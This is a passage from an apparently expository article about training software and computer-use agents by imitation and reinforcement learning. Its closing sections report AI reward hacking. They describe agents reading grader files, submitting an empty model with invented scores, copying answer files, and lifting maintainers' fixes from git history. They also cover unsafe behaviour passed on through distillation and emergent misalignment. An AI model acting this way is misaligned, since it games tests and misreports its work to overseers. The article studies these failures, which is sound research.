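On a test set of web actions, 91.7% of the new labels were correct, compared with 72.3% of TongUI's. The labelling model's accuracy may be lower on desktop tutorials, because the test set came from the same kind of automated browsing as its training data. Poor labels still improved the general-purpose Qwen model, which could hardly use a computer, but they made the specialist model, UI-TARS, worse. UI-TARS was also being trained on its own guesses in that experiment, which probably contributed to the decline.

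Another of their experiments tests the effect of the actions separately from that of the screenshots. They put examples from relevant tutorials in the prompt of OpenAI's o3, without any training. Screenshots alone left its OSWorld-Verified score at 21.8%. Adding the inferred actions raised it to 23.0%, and also adding written reasoning raised it to 24.3%. The differences are small, but the three kinds of prompt ranked in the same order for two other models.

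Standard Intelligence describes the largest project of this kind on its own web page, *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*. The company reports that it trained a labelling model on 40,000 hours of logged recordings, collected 11 million hours of screen video, and used part of that video to train a policy. The policy predicts key presses and mouse movements directly from video, without written reasoning. In the company's internal tests, training on inferred labels worked better than training on true logs for hitting targets and handling menus, but typing improved more slowly. The company had far fewer true logs and cut the run on true logs short when the model began to repeat them, so the comparison partly reflects the difference in the amount of data. The company gives no scores on public benchmarks.

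### What a video can't show

Some actions leave no immediate trace on the screen. Copying text with a keyboard shortcut usually changes nothing visible, so Standard Intelligence's labelling model can infer the copy only from the later paste. Key presses are hard to see, which also helps explain why Lu and colleagues' detector found only 8% of them. Different actions can also lead to the same result. For example, the next frame may look the same whether a user saves a file from a menu or with a shortcut. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) concludes that a labelling model needs enough examples with recorded actions to deal with this.

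The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that labelling errors accumulate in unusual situations, where reliable examples matter most. For example, training an agent to recover from opening the wrong menu requires examples of people doing so, but the labelling model may have been trained on few such recoveries and may mislabel them. Commits don't have this problem, since Git records rare edits as exactly as common ones.

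The alternative is to log the actions as people work. *CUA-Suite* (2026) contains about 55 hours of expert recordings with cursor movements, covering 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop applications. That is far less video than YouTube holds, and logging is expensive. According to Song and colleagues, an earlier dataset of 22,000 tasks cost more than $32,000 and took six months.

Roboticists use a similar mixture of logged and inferred actions. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) turned videos of people into synthetic videos of a robot, then inferred the robot's actions with a model trained on demonstrations in which a person controlled a real robot. The model located the wrist less accurately than a separate reconstruction of the person's hand did, so the researchers used the reconstruction to correct the wrist position in each inferred action.

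### Diffs as the input in NetHack

Some research uses diffs as part of the model's input, whereas training on code changes teaches the model to produce them. In *diff History for Neural Language Agents*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024) trained language models to play NetHack, a dungeon game that can last for many thousands of moves. The model reads diffs and predicts a game move. In LintSeq, by the same researchers, the model writes diffs.

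A program first describes the game in words. Each description is long and mostly repeats the previous one, so the researchers keep the first in full and replace each later one with its difference from the one before:

Δo_k = diff(o_{k−1}, o_k)

The model reads this history, together with the earlier moves, and predicts the next move a_t. A single turn might look like this (the wording is invented):

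```
INPUT:   - Health: 14
         + Health: 11
         + A jackal is next to you, to the west.
OUTPUT:  west
```

With a commit, the model would have to write the lines marked plus and minus. Here they report what the game did.

The training data came from AutoAscend, a bot that plays by handwritten rules, so every action was known exactly. The team fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on 32 million of its moves. The model with diffs averaged 1,885 points, and the one with full descriptions averaged 31. Doubling the data raised the score to 2,766, about the same as the best previous neural network, which had trained on 1,800 times as many moves. But neural networks trained to copy this bot still played much worse than handwritten bots, even with perfect labels.

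Diffs made NetHack's observations several times shorter, so more of the history fitted into the model's input. Diffs also helped in BabyAI-Text, a simpler game where they made the observations about three times as long because most of the description changes at every step. The model still needed roughly a quarter less training to reach the same final score, so shorter observations can't be the only benefit. Piterbarg and colleagues suggest that a diff also directs the model's attention to what has changed.

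Training the NetHack model to predict observations as well as moves raised the score with full descriptions from 31 to 344 but lowered the score with diffs from 1,885 to 1,094. Whether predicting observations helps may depend on how much the model already gets out of its input, which could be one reason for the conflicting results in coding. The experiment supports showing an agent what has changed, but it isn't evidence that learning to write code changes makes a better agent.

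### Web research without live searches

In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba wanted to mid-train a web-research agent, AgentFounder, on hundreds of billions of tokens. Running an agent to produce that much data would have meant paying for an enormous number of searches, so they had language models write most of the actions without carrying them out.

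The process starts with facts taken from web pages, Wikipedia and the saved results of old searches, which the team files under the people, places or things they concern. A model combines several facts into a question. In one example, facts filed under Paris become a roundabout question about which airline ordered as many aircraft outright as it took options on at the Paris Air Show. The model then produces two kinds of example:

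- For planning, it analyses the question and writes the first step, usually a search, which nobody runs. A second model judges whether that step would be likely to turn up the necessary facts.
- For reasoning, it breaks the question into parts and guesses an answer from memory. It then receives the facts and corrects its reasoning. The team keeps the example if the final answer is right.

The planning data needs filtering because only half of the first steps were sound without it. The filter removed 43.5% of the examples, but only 82% of those left were sound.

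The team also reused agent runs that it had discarded from earlier training. At each step of an old run, a model writes several alternatives to the agent's action. The training text lists these and the original action in random order, followed by the agent's choice and its real result. The text ends with a verdict on whether the run succeeded. A model trained on this text practises picking one action out of several, but in a failed run the choice it learns to predict may be a bad one. The verdict comes after the choice, so it can't affect that prediction, and the alternatives have no results, so the data doesn't show whether any of them would have worked better.

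Su and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens in two stages, the second with longer documents. They then fine-tuned it on three different SFT sets and did the same with the original base model. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, GAIA tests general research with tools, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions. Each cell gives the percentage solved without and with the extra training:

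| SFT set | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.9, 31.4 | 29.8, 35.6 | 67.0, 72.8 | 23.5, 30.4 |
| B | 28.6, 39.9 | 35.6, 43.3 | 71.8, 72.8 | 27.0, 31.5 |
| C | 24.5, 38.8 | 36.7, 44.3 | 68.9, 71.8 | 27.9, 28.9 |

All 12 scores rose, which is more consistent than most of the results for code changes. Some of the gains are tiny, since one point on GAIA is one question out of 103. The comparison also lacks a model trained on 300 billion tokens of the same facts written as ordinary text, so it's unclear how much of the gains came from practice at planning and how much from extra reading.

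The ablations, which all use SFT set A, are harder to interpret. With 50 billion tokens of planning and reasoning data, the model scored 31.4% on BrowseComp, 37.0% on BrowseComp-ZH and 72.8% on GAIA. Replacing part of that data with the reworked old runs left the BrowseComp score unchanged, raised BrowseComp-ZH by 3.1 points and lowered GAIA by 2.9. Su and colleagues attribute the fall on GAIA to normal variation, but the rise on BrowseComp-ZH is about the same size, so it may be variation too. Two runs in the paper that seem to use almost the same recipe differ by 5.8 points on BrowseComp-ZH.

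Most of the benefit may also come early in training. Averaged over several benchmarks, the share of questions the model solved at least once in three attempts rose from 54.2% to 62.2% over 315 billion tokens, and 3.8 of those eight points came in the first 15 billion. In single attempts at BrowseComp, a version trained in two stages on 50 billion tokens scored 35.5%, while the finished model scored 31.4% with the same SFT. The laboratory still kept the approach for a later model, and *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes synthetic planning, reasoning and decision-making actions in that model's mid-training.

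### Where the actions come from and how success is checked

| Domain | Source of the actions | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Git's record of the edit | The project's tests |
| Minecraft | A model infers them from video | The items the player collects or makes |
| Desktop software | A model infers them from recordings, or software logs them | A script inspects the computer at the end |
| NetHack | A bot's moves, logged exactly | The game's score |
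| Web research | A model writes them, mostly without running them | Comparison with a known answer |

Code has a further advantage in the last column. A merged pull request that includes tests supplies both an action to copy and a way to check other attempts at the same problem, so Jimenez and colleagues could build SWE-bench from existing projects. A YouTube tutorial supplies only an uncertain version of the action. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains that somebody has to provide an instruction, a saved virtual machine state and a script that checks the result for each OSWorld task. Web research falls in between. The facts used to write a synthetic question also supply its answer, but checking a short answer won't reveal whether the agent reached it by a lucky guess.

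## What does reinforcement learning add?

A merged pull request that includes tests can train a model in three ways. The model can learn to copy the developer's edit, as it did in most of the experiments so far. It can also write its own edit and earn a reward, either for resembling the developer's edit or for passing the tests. Training with either reward is reinforcement learning (RL).

| Role of the commit | What training rewards | What it requires |
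|---|---|---|
| A demonstration | A high probability for the developer's exact edit | The old code, the message and the edit |
| A reference patch | An edit that resembles the developer's | The same, plus computing power for the model's own attempts |
| A task with tests | Any edit that passes | All of the above, plus good tests and a copy of the project that runs |

In RL, the model writes the whole answer itself, so it practices continuing from its own mistakes. Copying existing code changes doesn't provide this practice, which matters because errors can compound. RL also makes any train of thought that leads to better patches more likely, so the model can learn to reason before it edits, even though commits rarely contain reasoning.

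### Rewarding a patch for its resemblance

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, used the developer's patch as a reference. They collected about 11 million merged pull requests from projects not in SWE-bench and selected those that fixed a reported bug. The model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, reads the issue and the full contents of the files the developer changed. It also reads some related files the developer didn't change, because in earlier experiments the model had learned to edit every file it saw. It reasons in writing, then writes its edits as search-and-replace blocks.

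A function in Python's standard library then compares the model's patch with the developer's. The reward is

−1 if the format is wrong, and 2M / T otherwise

Here M is the number of matching characters and T is the total length of both patches, so an identical patch scores 1.

This reward can score a wrong line higher than a correct one. Suppose the developer wrote `if n <= 0:`, which has 10 characters. For whole numbers, `if n < 1:` is equivalent. It has 9 characters, 8 of which match, so it scores 2 × 8 / 19 = 0.84. The line `if n <= 1:` is wrong because it also accepts 1, but 9 of its 10 characters match, so it scores 2 × 9 / 20 = 0.90.

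The result is worse for the repair of last(), which the developer wrote as `return items[-1]`. The correct alternative `return items[len(items) - 1]` scores 0.73, while `return items[1]`, which returns the second item instead of the last, scores 0.97.

In a full patch, the scores are closer together because the attempts share many lines. If both versions of the test on n came with 80 characters of identical context, they would score 0.983 and 0.989. But the training method, GRPO, subtracts the problem's average reward from each attempt's reward, as in Kimi-Dev's RL stage, and usually divides the result by the standard deviation. If half of the attempts contained the correct line and half the wrong one, the correct attempts would get −1 and the wrong ones +1, however small the gap. Cursor leaves out the division when it trains its coding model because the division magnifies small differences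 between equally correct attempts, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

Rewarding similarity to the real patch has the advantage of giving partial credit. Wei and colleagues also trained a model that earned a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for any other patch in the right format. Its average reward was still close to zero at the end of training, because real patches vary too much for exact matches to be common. It was also worse at repairs than the model trained on similarity.

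### Running the tests

Tests can correct the error in the example, since they check what the code does instead of how it looks:

| Line | Similarity | n = 0 | n = 0.5 | n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if n <= 0:` (the developer's) | 1.00 | True | False | False |
| `if n < 1:` | 0.84 | True | True | False |
| `if n <= 1:` | 0.90 | True | True | True |

If the tests use 0 and 1, the first two lines pass and the third fails, which is correct for whole numbers. If they use only 0 and 5, all three pass, so the wrong line also earns the full reward. If the function must also handle fractions, `if n < 1:` is wrong too, but only a test with a number between 0 and 1 would reveal it.

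Tests are also a poor measure of whether a patch is readable or changes more than it should. Some are too strict, such as the SWE-bench tests that require a function name not given in the issue. A model trained on incomplete tests may learn to exploit the gaps, which is both a safety concern and a technical one.

The main disadvantage of tests is the expense of running code, which isn't necessary when training a model to copy a diff. Wei and colleagues chose similarity partly because of this expense and because many projects have no working environment. For Composer 2, Cursor runs each coding environment in a separate virtual machine that can hold a complete set of development tools, including a browser. Its system manages hundreds of thousands of these machines per cluster and can start more than 500 a second. It also has to control their internet access and save their memory so that a crash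 doesn't destroy a long attempt.

Similarity scoring falls between the two in how much computation it needs. SWE-RL ran for 1,600 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 issues per step, so the model wrote about 819,000 answers. A program could score each answer without installing the project.

### What SWE-RL achieved

The finished SWE-RL model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, which the team believed was the best result at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. To reach that score, it wrote 500 patches per issue and chose one using tests, some of which it had written itself. With 20 patches per issue, it scored 33.6%. NVIDIA's much smaller Lightning now solves over 60% in one attempt.

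A comparison with one patch per issue shows more clearly what RL added. Wei and colleagues gave each model the files that needed changing and measured the percentage of issues it solved. They also trained a version of Llama by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), using the same collection of pull requests as a starting point:

| Model | Edits in the right format | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama, one answer | 12.2 | 5.4 |
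| Original Llama, most common of 20 answers | 44.6 | 16.6 |
| After SFT | 96.2 | 29.6 |
| After RL | 95.6 | 34.8 |

Much of the RL model's improvement over the original model came from learning the edit format. The original model solved about 44% of the issues for which it wrote a valid edit, compared with 36% for the RL model, though the original may have written valid edits mostly for easier issues. Format can't explain the RL model's 5.2-point lead over the SFT model, because the SFT model followed the format slightly more often than the RL model did.

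The SFT model, however, learned from reasoning and edits that the original Llama wrote with the real patch in view, much as the summaries in *daVinci-Dev* came from a model that already had the answer. The team kept the edits that passed a format check. The comparison therefore shows only that RL beat this kind of imitation. The team didn't try a reward based on tests, so we also can't tell how much the similarity reward hurt the model by penalising correct alternatives.

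The team then tested all three models on other tasks. The SFT data included general programming and conversation to protect the model's other abilities, while the RL data included only software issues.

| Test | Original Llama | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short functions) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (using libraries), completion | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, instructions | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
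| CRUXEval (working out a program's input) | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval (working out a program's output) | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient answer format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

The RL model did at least as well as the original and better than the SFT model on every test. But Wei and colleagues overstate the contrast when they write that SFT made the model worse on average while RL improved it on all five kinds of task. RL did not improve the use of libraries. The average decline after SFT also depends on the strict scoring of MATH, which counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. SFT lowers the average score over the five kinds of task from 63.2 to 61.8 with strict scoring but raises it from 64.7 to 65.4 with lenient scoring. Lenient scoring also cuts RL's gain in mathematics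 from 10.5 points to 2.8.

RL improved performance most clearly on working out what a program does, but SFT achieved most of the same improvement. The RL model wrote longer reasoning, and in some examples it reconsiders its first diagnosis and tries alternatives. These changes may have helped on other tasks, but the experiment doesn't show whether any benefit came from better reasoning or just more of it.

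The same paper also tested action prediction separately. The team mid-trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 billion tokens, mostly pull requests, with the code context masked out of the loss. After SFT, the model solved 31.0% of SWE-bench Verified in the same harness, a strong result for its size, but its general abilities had declined. The team didn't apply RL to this model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the two methods would have worked better together.

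### What RL needs from the starting model

As in Kimi-Dev's RL stage, a model rewarded only for passing tests learns nothing from a problem when all of its attempts fail, or when all of them succeed. For G independent attempts, each with a chance p of success, the probability of getting at least one success and one failure is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 15% when p is 1% and 56% when p is 5%. Training a model to copy actions can therefore prepare it for RL by raising p from almost zero to a few percent. A reward based on similarity to a reference patch depends less on this preparation, because failed patches rarely get exactly the same score and RL can learn from the differences.

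Training a model to copy demonstrations can also make later RL less effective. Suppose two models each solve half of their problems on average. One has a 50% chance on every problem, so nearly every group of 16 attempts contains both successes and failures. The other always solves the same half and never solves the rest, so all attempts at a problem have the same outcome and RL has nothing to learn from. Both models would score about the same on a benchmark with one attempt per problem. Long training on a small set of demonstrations could push a model towards the second case, because it concentrates probability on one answer.

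### Composer 2: more pretraining before RL

Cursor reports the most direct evidence that prediction can prepare a model for RL. To build Composer 2, Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, and trained it further on mostly code. Cursor then gave the model a short round of SFT and a large amount of RL in the same harness its customers use.

To test whether the first stage was useful, the company trained three versions of a smaller Qwen coding model on small, medium and large amounts of the mixture. Each version then went through SFT on a small dataset and an identical RL run. The versions with lower prediction loss after SFT earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps.

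That is only three points from one model, and the report doesn't describe the mixture as code changes, so it could be largely finished files. The comparison also lacks a control trained on the same number of tokens of other data. The result supports further training on code before RL, but not training on diffs in particular.

This result need not conflict with NVIDIA's, where prediction loss was too unreliable to use for choosing the training data. Cursor varied only the amount of data from one mixture, and NVIDIA's measurements also improved when its models trained on more tokens. A measurement can improve with more training on the same mixture and still be unreliable for comparing two mixtures.

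Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, while Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7% and Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness. Kimi's developers report 73.0% for Kimi K2.5, presumably with their own set-up, so some of Composer 2's gain may come from practice with Cursor's tools. Cursor doesn't report results for the full model without the extra pretraining, so we can't tell how much of the rest came from that pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning.

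RL also let Cursor reward qualities that a commit doesn't label, such as good coding style and communication. The company penalised the model for effort and for making to-do lists and leaving them unfinished. The penalty for effort rises steeply at first and then more slowly, which encourages quick answers to easy requests but leaves room for long work on hard ones. During RL, the model also developed some habits that needed further rewards to correct, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments.

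Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. For Composer 2, both the average score and the best score from several attempts rose throughout RL. This suggests RL widened the range of problems the model could solve, at least within the number of attempts Cursor tried.

### When SFT goes on too long

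*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on mathematics. Repeating the SFT data usually kept raising the score before RL, but RL then added less. One Mistral model's score after SFT improved for up to four passes through the data, but its final score after RL stopped improving after two. SFT greatly improved a Qwen model's score, but the model did worse after SFT and RL than with RL alone.

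Some repetition still helped. In most of Kang and colleagues' experiments, two passes over half of the examples gave better results than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. Scores before and after RL were correlated, but the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts was a better predictor. When they varied the amount of SFT given to a Llama model, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the final result, compared with 0.75 for the average score in single attempts. This fits the example of the two models, since RL can reinforce correct solutions that a model produces only some of the time.

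Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, looked at a more extreme case. They gave a model with 4 billion parameters either 2 or 32 passes through the same mathematics data, followed by the same RL:

| Passes of SFT | Average before RL | Average after RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |

After 32 passes, the model put nearly all of its probability on a single next token. During RL, its gradients (which determine how training changes the model) were larger, but its parameters moved less. Averaging the overtrained model's parameters with those of the original model before RL partly reversed the damage, raising the final score to 17.0.

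They also trained an agent with 8 billion parameters on customer-service tasks. After RL, the version with too much SFT solved 70.3% of the retail tasks, while the version with moderate SFT solved 78.3%. They write that the overtrained version was also worse on airline tasks, but in their table it scored higher, at 19.9% against 16.1%. The evidence that the effect carries over to agents is therefore weaker than they suggest.

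Other experiments give conflicting results on how much SFT before RL is too much. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model did worse after RL the more steps of general SFT it had first, and it did best with none. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) found that RL added less after longer SFT, but models that scored higher before RL still tended to score higher after it.

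The content of the demonstrations also affects how well a model learns from RL. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained Llama models with scarce data or unreliable rewards. SFT on written reasoning prepared the models to learn from RL, but SFT on answers alone mostly didn't. Continued pretraining followed by SFT on reasoning worked best. A bare diff resembles an answer without the working, so this result suggests that code changes combined with recorded reasoning would prepare a model better than the changes alone.

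None of these experiments trained on commits, and most of the harm came from repeating a small dataset many times. Mid-training usually avoids such repetition. In NVIDIA's 500-billion-token run, for example, the model read each pull request about once and each agent trace about 1.3 times on average. The risk to RL may therefore come more from the SFT that follows mid-training than from action prediction. Singhal and colleagues hope mid-training can do some of the work of SFT, so that SFT can stay short and leave more for RL to improve.

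### NVIDIA's 20 steps of RL

NVIDIA's results give two indirect hints about whether this works. The first is the share of SWE-bench Verified problems that Lightning solved at least once in three attempts, a rough version of the measure that predicted RL results in mathematics. After full SFT, 500 billion tokens of mid-training raised this share from 72.2% to 75.0%, so mid-training doesn't seem to have narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. But the mid-training data included agent traces. In a smaller experiment without traces, the share rose from 69.8% to 72.6%, though the base model scored 71.8% when the team retested it. On SWE-bench Multilingual, mid-training without traces didn't change the share.

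The other hint comes from a short RL run. Singhal and colleagues took Lightning with and without 100 billion tokens of mid-training, gave both versions full SFT, and then trained them for 20 steps on the same prompts. The tasks included coding, tool use and reasoning, and the team kept only prompts on which each model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The scores are percentages of SWE-bench Verified solved in one attempt:

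| Model | Before RL | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 | 60.4 |
| Mid-training | 63.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 63.0 |

The mid-trained model kept its lead of two to three points. During training, it also earned about 4% more reward, wrote 12% shorter answers and made about a tenth as many formatting errors. On Terminal-Bench, the model without mid-training went from solving 46.1% of tasks at least once in eight attempts to solving 39.3%, a drop of only six tasks. The mid-trained model's share stayed about level.

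RL didn't improve either model on SWE-bench Verified, so it's unclear from this run whether mid-training increases or reduces the gain from RL. The team ran each version only once and says that 20 steps are too few to measure a gain. It also struggled to get clear gains from RL on Lightning after strong SFT, and RL on the larger Super model took too much computing power.

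## Is an agent trained by imitation safer?

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for attempts that score well without doing the job, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Copying a programmer's edit involves no score, so some people argue that training agents by imitation alone could avoid the problem. Others object that a model can learn bad conduct by copying it, or that developers shouldn't train models to act at all.

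### The case for copying people

Suppose that last() should return the last item of a list, but its only test checks whether last([3]) returns 3. Under RL, the line `return 3` earns the full reward and becomes more likely. A model that learns from commits gives this line almost no probability, because developers very rarely repair a function that way. This difference grows as models improve, because a more capable model trained with RL is better at finding gaps between a test and its purpose, while a better imitator only gets closer to what people do.

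The argument also relies on the record being fixed. By the time a model trains on a commit, the developer has already made the edit, and nothing the model writes can change it. The model can lower its loss only by predicting better. Under RL, a model may be able to raise its score by changing something in its environment, such as the test file.

Mistakes in the data should also do less damage than mistakes in a reward. If ten developers each make a different mistake, copying them produces a clumsier agent, but the mistakes don't push it toward a single aim, whereas a flawed reward pushes every attempt in the same direction.

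The argument that imitation is safer is strongest for an agent that learns only from a fixed record of human actions that nobody has selected by score. Few coding agents now meet those conditions.

### How often the two kinds of model cheat

No published experiment seems to have trained the same base model once on recorded actions and once with RL, then compared how often the two versions exploit flaws in their tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closest. It gives an agent realistic multi-step tasks, such as searching a service log or training a small model, and leaves shortcuts available. The instructions don't mention cheating or oversight. A program checks the record of each run for exploits, such as reading the grader's files or editing the checker. Thaman reviewed 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms.

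Two of the 13 models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share the same architecture and pretraining. V3's later training was mainly SFT, while R1-Zero went straight from the base model to RL. V3's exploit rate was 0.6% and R1-Zero's was 13.9%, with a gap in all four kinds of task. In one run, R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions and found that it never loads the trained model. R1-Zero then submitted an empty model file with invented scores and described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

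These rates are based on small numbers. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of one to seven tasks, which makes 180 tasks in total if each task in a chain is counted. The percentages would then correspond to one exploit by V3 and 25 by R1-Zero.

Thaman calls the comparison observational because everything about the two models' post-training differs. R1-Zero had more RL, but it also lacked the demonstrations of ordinary conduct that V3 had learned from, which could explain some of the gap. The comparison also doesn't test training on code changes.

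RL doesn't always lead to a high exploit rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of zero, although it appeared after RL had become a standard part of training for major model families, a change that *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) dates to DeepSeek-R1. But models with rates near zero cheated more on harder versions of the tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, judged 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents to be reward hacking. Prompting the agents to consider whether their results were valid lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and they often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid. Exploit rates depend heavily on the task, so a low rate on one benchmark is weak evidence that an agent will behave well elsewhere.

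### When the record comes from other agents

The argument that imitation is safer assumes that the model copies people, but agents now write many of the records it learns from. Agents helped write every change in AgentPack, and NVIDIA's mid-training mixture contains over a million agent runs. Many of these agents were probably trained with RL, so a model that copies them can pick up habits that RL produced, even if it never receives a reward itself.

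In one of Thaman's examples, the task is to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 instead listed the task's folder, found a file with the grader's answers and copied them in two calls. Its output was correct, so anyone collecting short, successful runs as training data would prefer this run to an honest one.

An agent can take a similar shortcut on coding tasks. If its repository includes later commits, the agent can search the history for the maintainers' fix and copy it. The copied fix passes the tests, so checking the result won't reveal the copying.

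Keeping only successful runs also brings a reward back into the process. If h is the share of runs that succeed honestly and c is the share that succeed by a shortcut, then

share of shortcuts among the runs kept = c / (h + c)

In an invented example, 100 attempts at an easy problem produce 60 honest successes and five that use a shortcut, so about 8% of the successful runs use the shortcut. A hard problem produces two honest successes and the same five shortcuts, which raises the share to 71%. A model that copies the successful runs would learn to cheat mainly on hard problems, although its training is ordinary imitation.

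Fine-tuning on such examples can have wider effects. Thaman summarises an experiment by Taylor and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models on many low-stakes reward hacks. The models then exploited flaws in new settings, and in some cases also behaved harmfully in unrelated ones.

### What filtering can remove

Singhal and colleagues filter NVIDIA's agent runs for unfinished runs, malformed tool calls, repetitive loops and leaked solutions. In an early snapshot, the filters removed 8,935 runs and kept 859,176. Of the removed runs, 6,960 were unfinished and 1,959 were loops that ended in failure. That leaves 16 removed for all other reasons, including leaked solutions.

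Sixteen is surprisingly few, given how often agents take shortcuts on the benchmarks above. Those benchmarks leave shortcuts in place on purpose, and the tasks behind NVIDIA's runs may have offered fewer. An earlier stage of collection may also have removed the worst cases. If neither explains the low number, the filter may be missing some cases. The team doesn't compare models trained with and without the filter, so its effect on how they behave is unknown.

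Removing every visible shortcut from the training data might not be enough to make an agent safe. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained student agents on filtered data from a teacher with an unsafe tendency. Unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points in a setting with structured commands. In another setting, where the student's tool calls actually ran, it was 20.0 points higher than in a control trained on data in the same format. The student became more likely to take a destructive action when instructions were ambiguous, though it mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions.

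Results varied widely between training runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A second kind of teacher, which misbehaved only in response to a trigger, didn't pass on its policy, but it had learned that behaviour only weakly. The researchers recommend testing both teacher and student in ambiguous situations instead of relying on inspecting the data. For a mixture like NVIDIA's, with runs from many agents, this would mean testing each teacher as well as the finished model.

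### Imitation on the model's own runs

DAgger and its successors train a model on situations its own actions lead to. In some versions, this gives the model a new way to game its training.

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher would give at each token. Training tries to reduce

the average, over histories h that the student writes, of D(student's choices given h, teacher's choices given h)

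where D measures how much the two disagree. The student can lower this average by choosing as the teacher would. It can also lower it by writing histories in which the teacher is easy to agree with.

*Mismatch Matters* (2026) found that a student model can lower its measured disagreement with its teacher by repeating itself. After enough repetition, the teacher also predicts more of the same, so the two agree even though the answer has become useless. In a controlled example, sixteen repetitions cut the measured disagreement by a factor of 63. The paper calls this "student-induced teacher hacking".

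Imitation can also go wrong because the teacher favours bad outputs. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), one teacher's signal favoured short, correct answers, and its student's accuracy rose by 16.2 points. Another teacher, a small Qwen model, favoured overlong and repetitive answers, and its student learned to produce them.

DAgger in its original form should be less likely to train a model to steer toward situations where the expert is easy to predict, because the model gets no credit for reaching them. The problem arises when training also rewards the model for which situations it reaches, which makes it a kind of RL.

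### Predicting an agent that behaves badly

A model trained only to predict may have no goals of its own and still be dangerous if it predicts an agent that has them. On this view, its safety depends on which agent it predicts. If a harness carries out each predicted action, a model that accurately predicts a careless agent will delete the same files that agent would have deleted.

The usual reply, that predicting an agent differs from being one, is correct but offers little protection to someone whose computer executes the predictions. The difference matters for whether a model would resist correction across many different settings. A model that secretly had a goal would depart from good predictions in ways that systematically served that goal, and writing what an ambitious character would write is no sign of this. The model also infers who is acting from its training data and prompt, and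 small changes in either can have unexpectedly large effects.

The best-known evidence comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models to write insecure code when users asked for help, without mentioning the security flaws. According to Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models also began to give toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, which Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

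Two controls didn't produce the effect. One trained the model on secure code. The other trained it on the same insecure code, but the user's request gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as testing a security scanner. The second control is more informative because it changed only the request.

The same distinction applies to commit data. A message such as "Add file upload", followed by a diff with an unnoticed security flaw, resembles the data that caused the effect. If the developer wrote in the message that the flaw is deliberate, for use in a test, the commit resembles the control. The developer in the first case meant no harm, but the model is trained only on the message and the code. Betley and colleagues built their dataset around flawed code, but in a large collection of commits the flaws are scattered among millions of ordinary changes. None of the experiments here tests whether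 such a small proportion of flawed code has any effect.

### How large and how general the effect is

Later experiments produced very different rates of misaligned answers:

| Source | Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) | Medicine | 26.8% |
| | Finance | 34.5% |
| | Sports | 27.3% |
| *Position* (2026) | Aesthetic preferences | 5.88% |
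| | Scatological preferences | 4.52% |
| Kaczér and colleagues (2026) | Misaligned code | 4.01% |

The first three figures come from models that researchers deliberately misaligned. Each figure is based on 1,344 answers to 168 questions outside the subject of the fine-tuning. *Position* used eight questions and counted only coherent answers. It also quotes the figure for misaligned code. The questions and models differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

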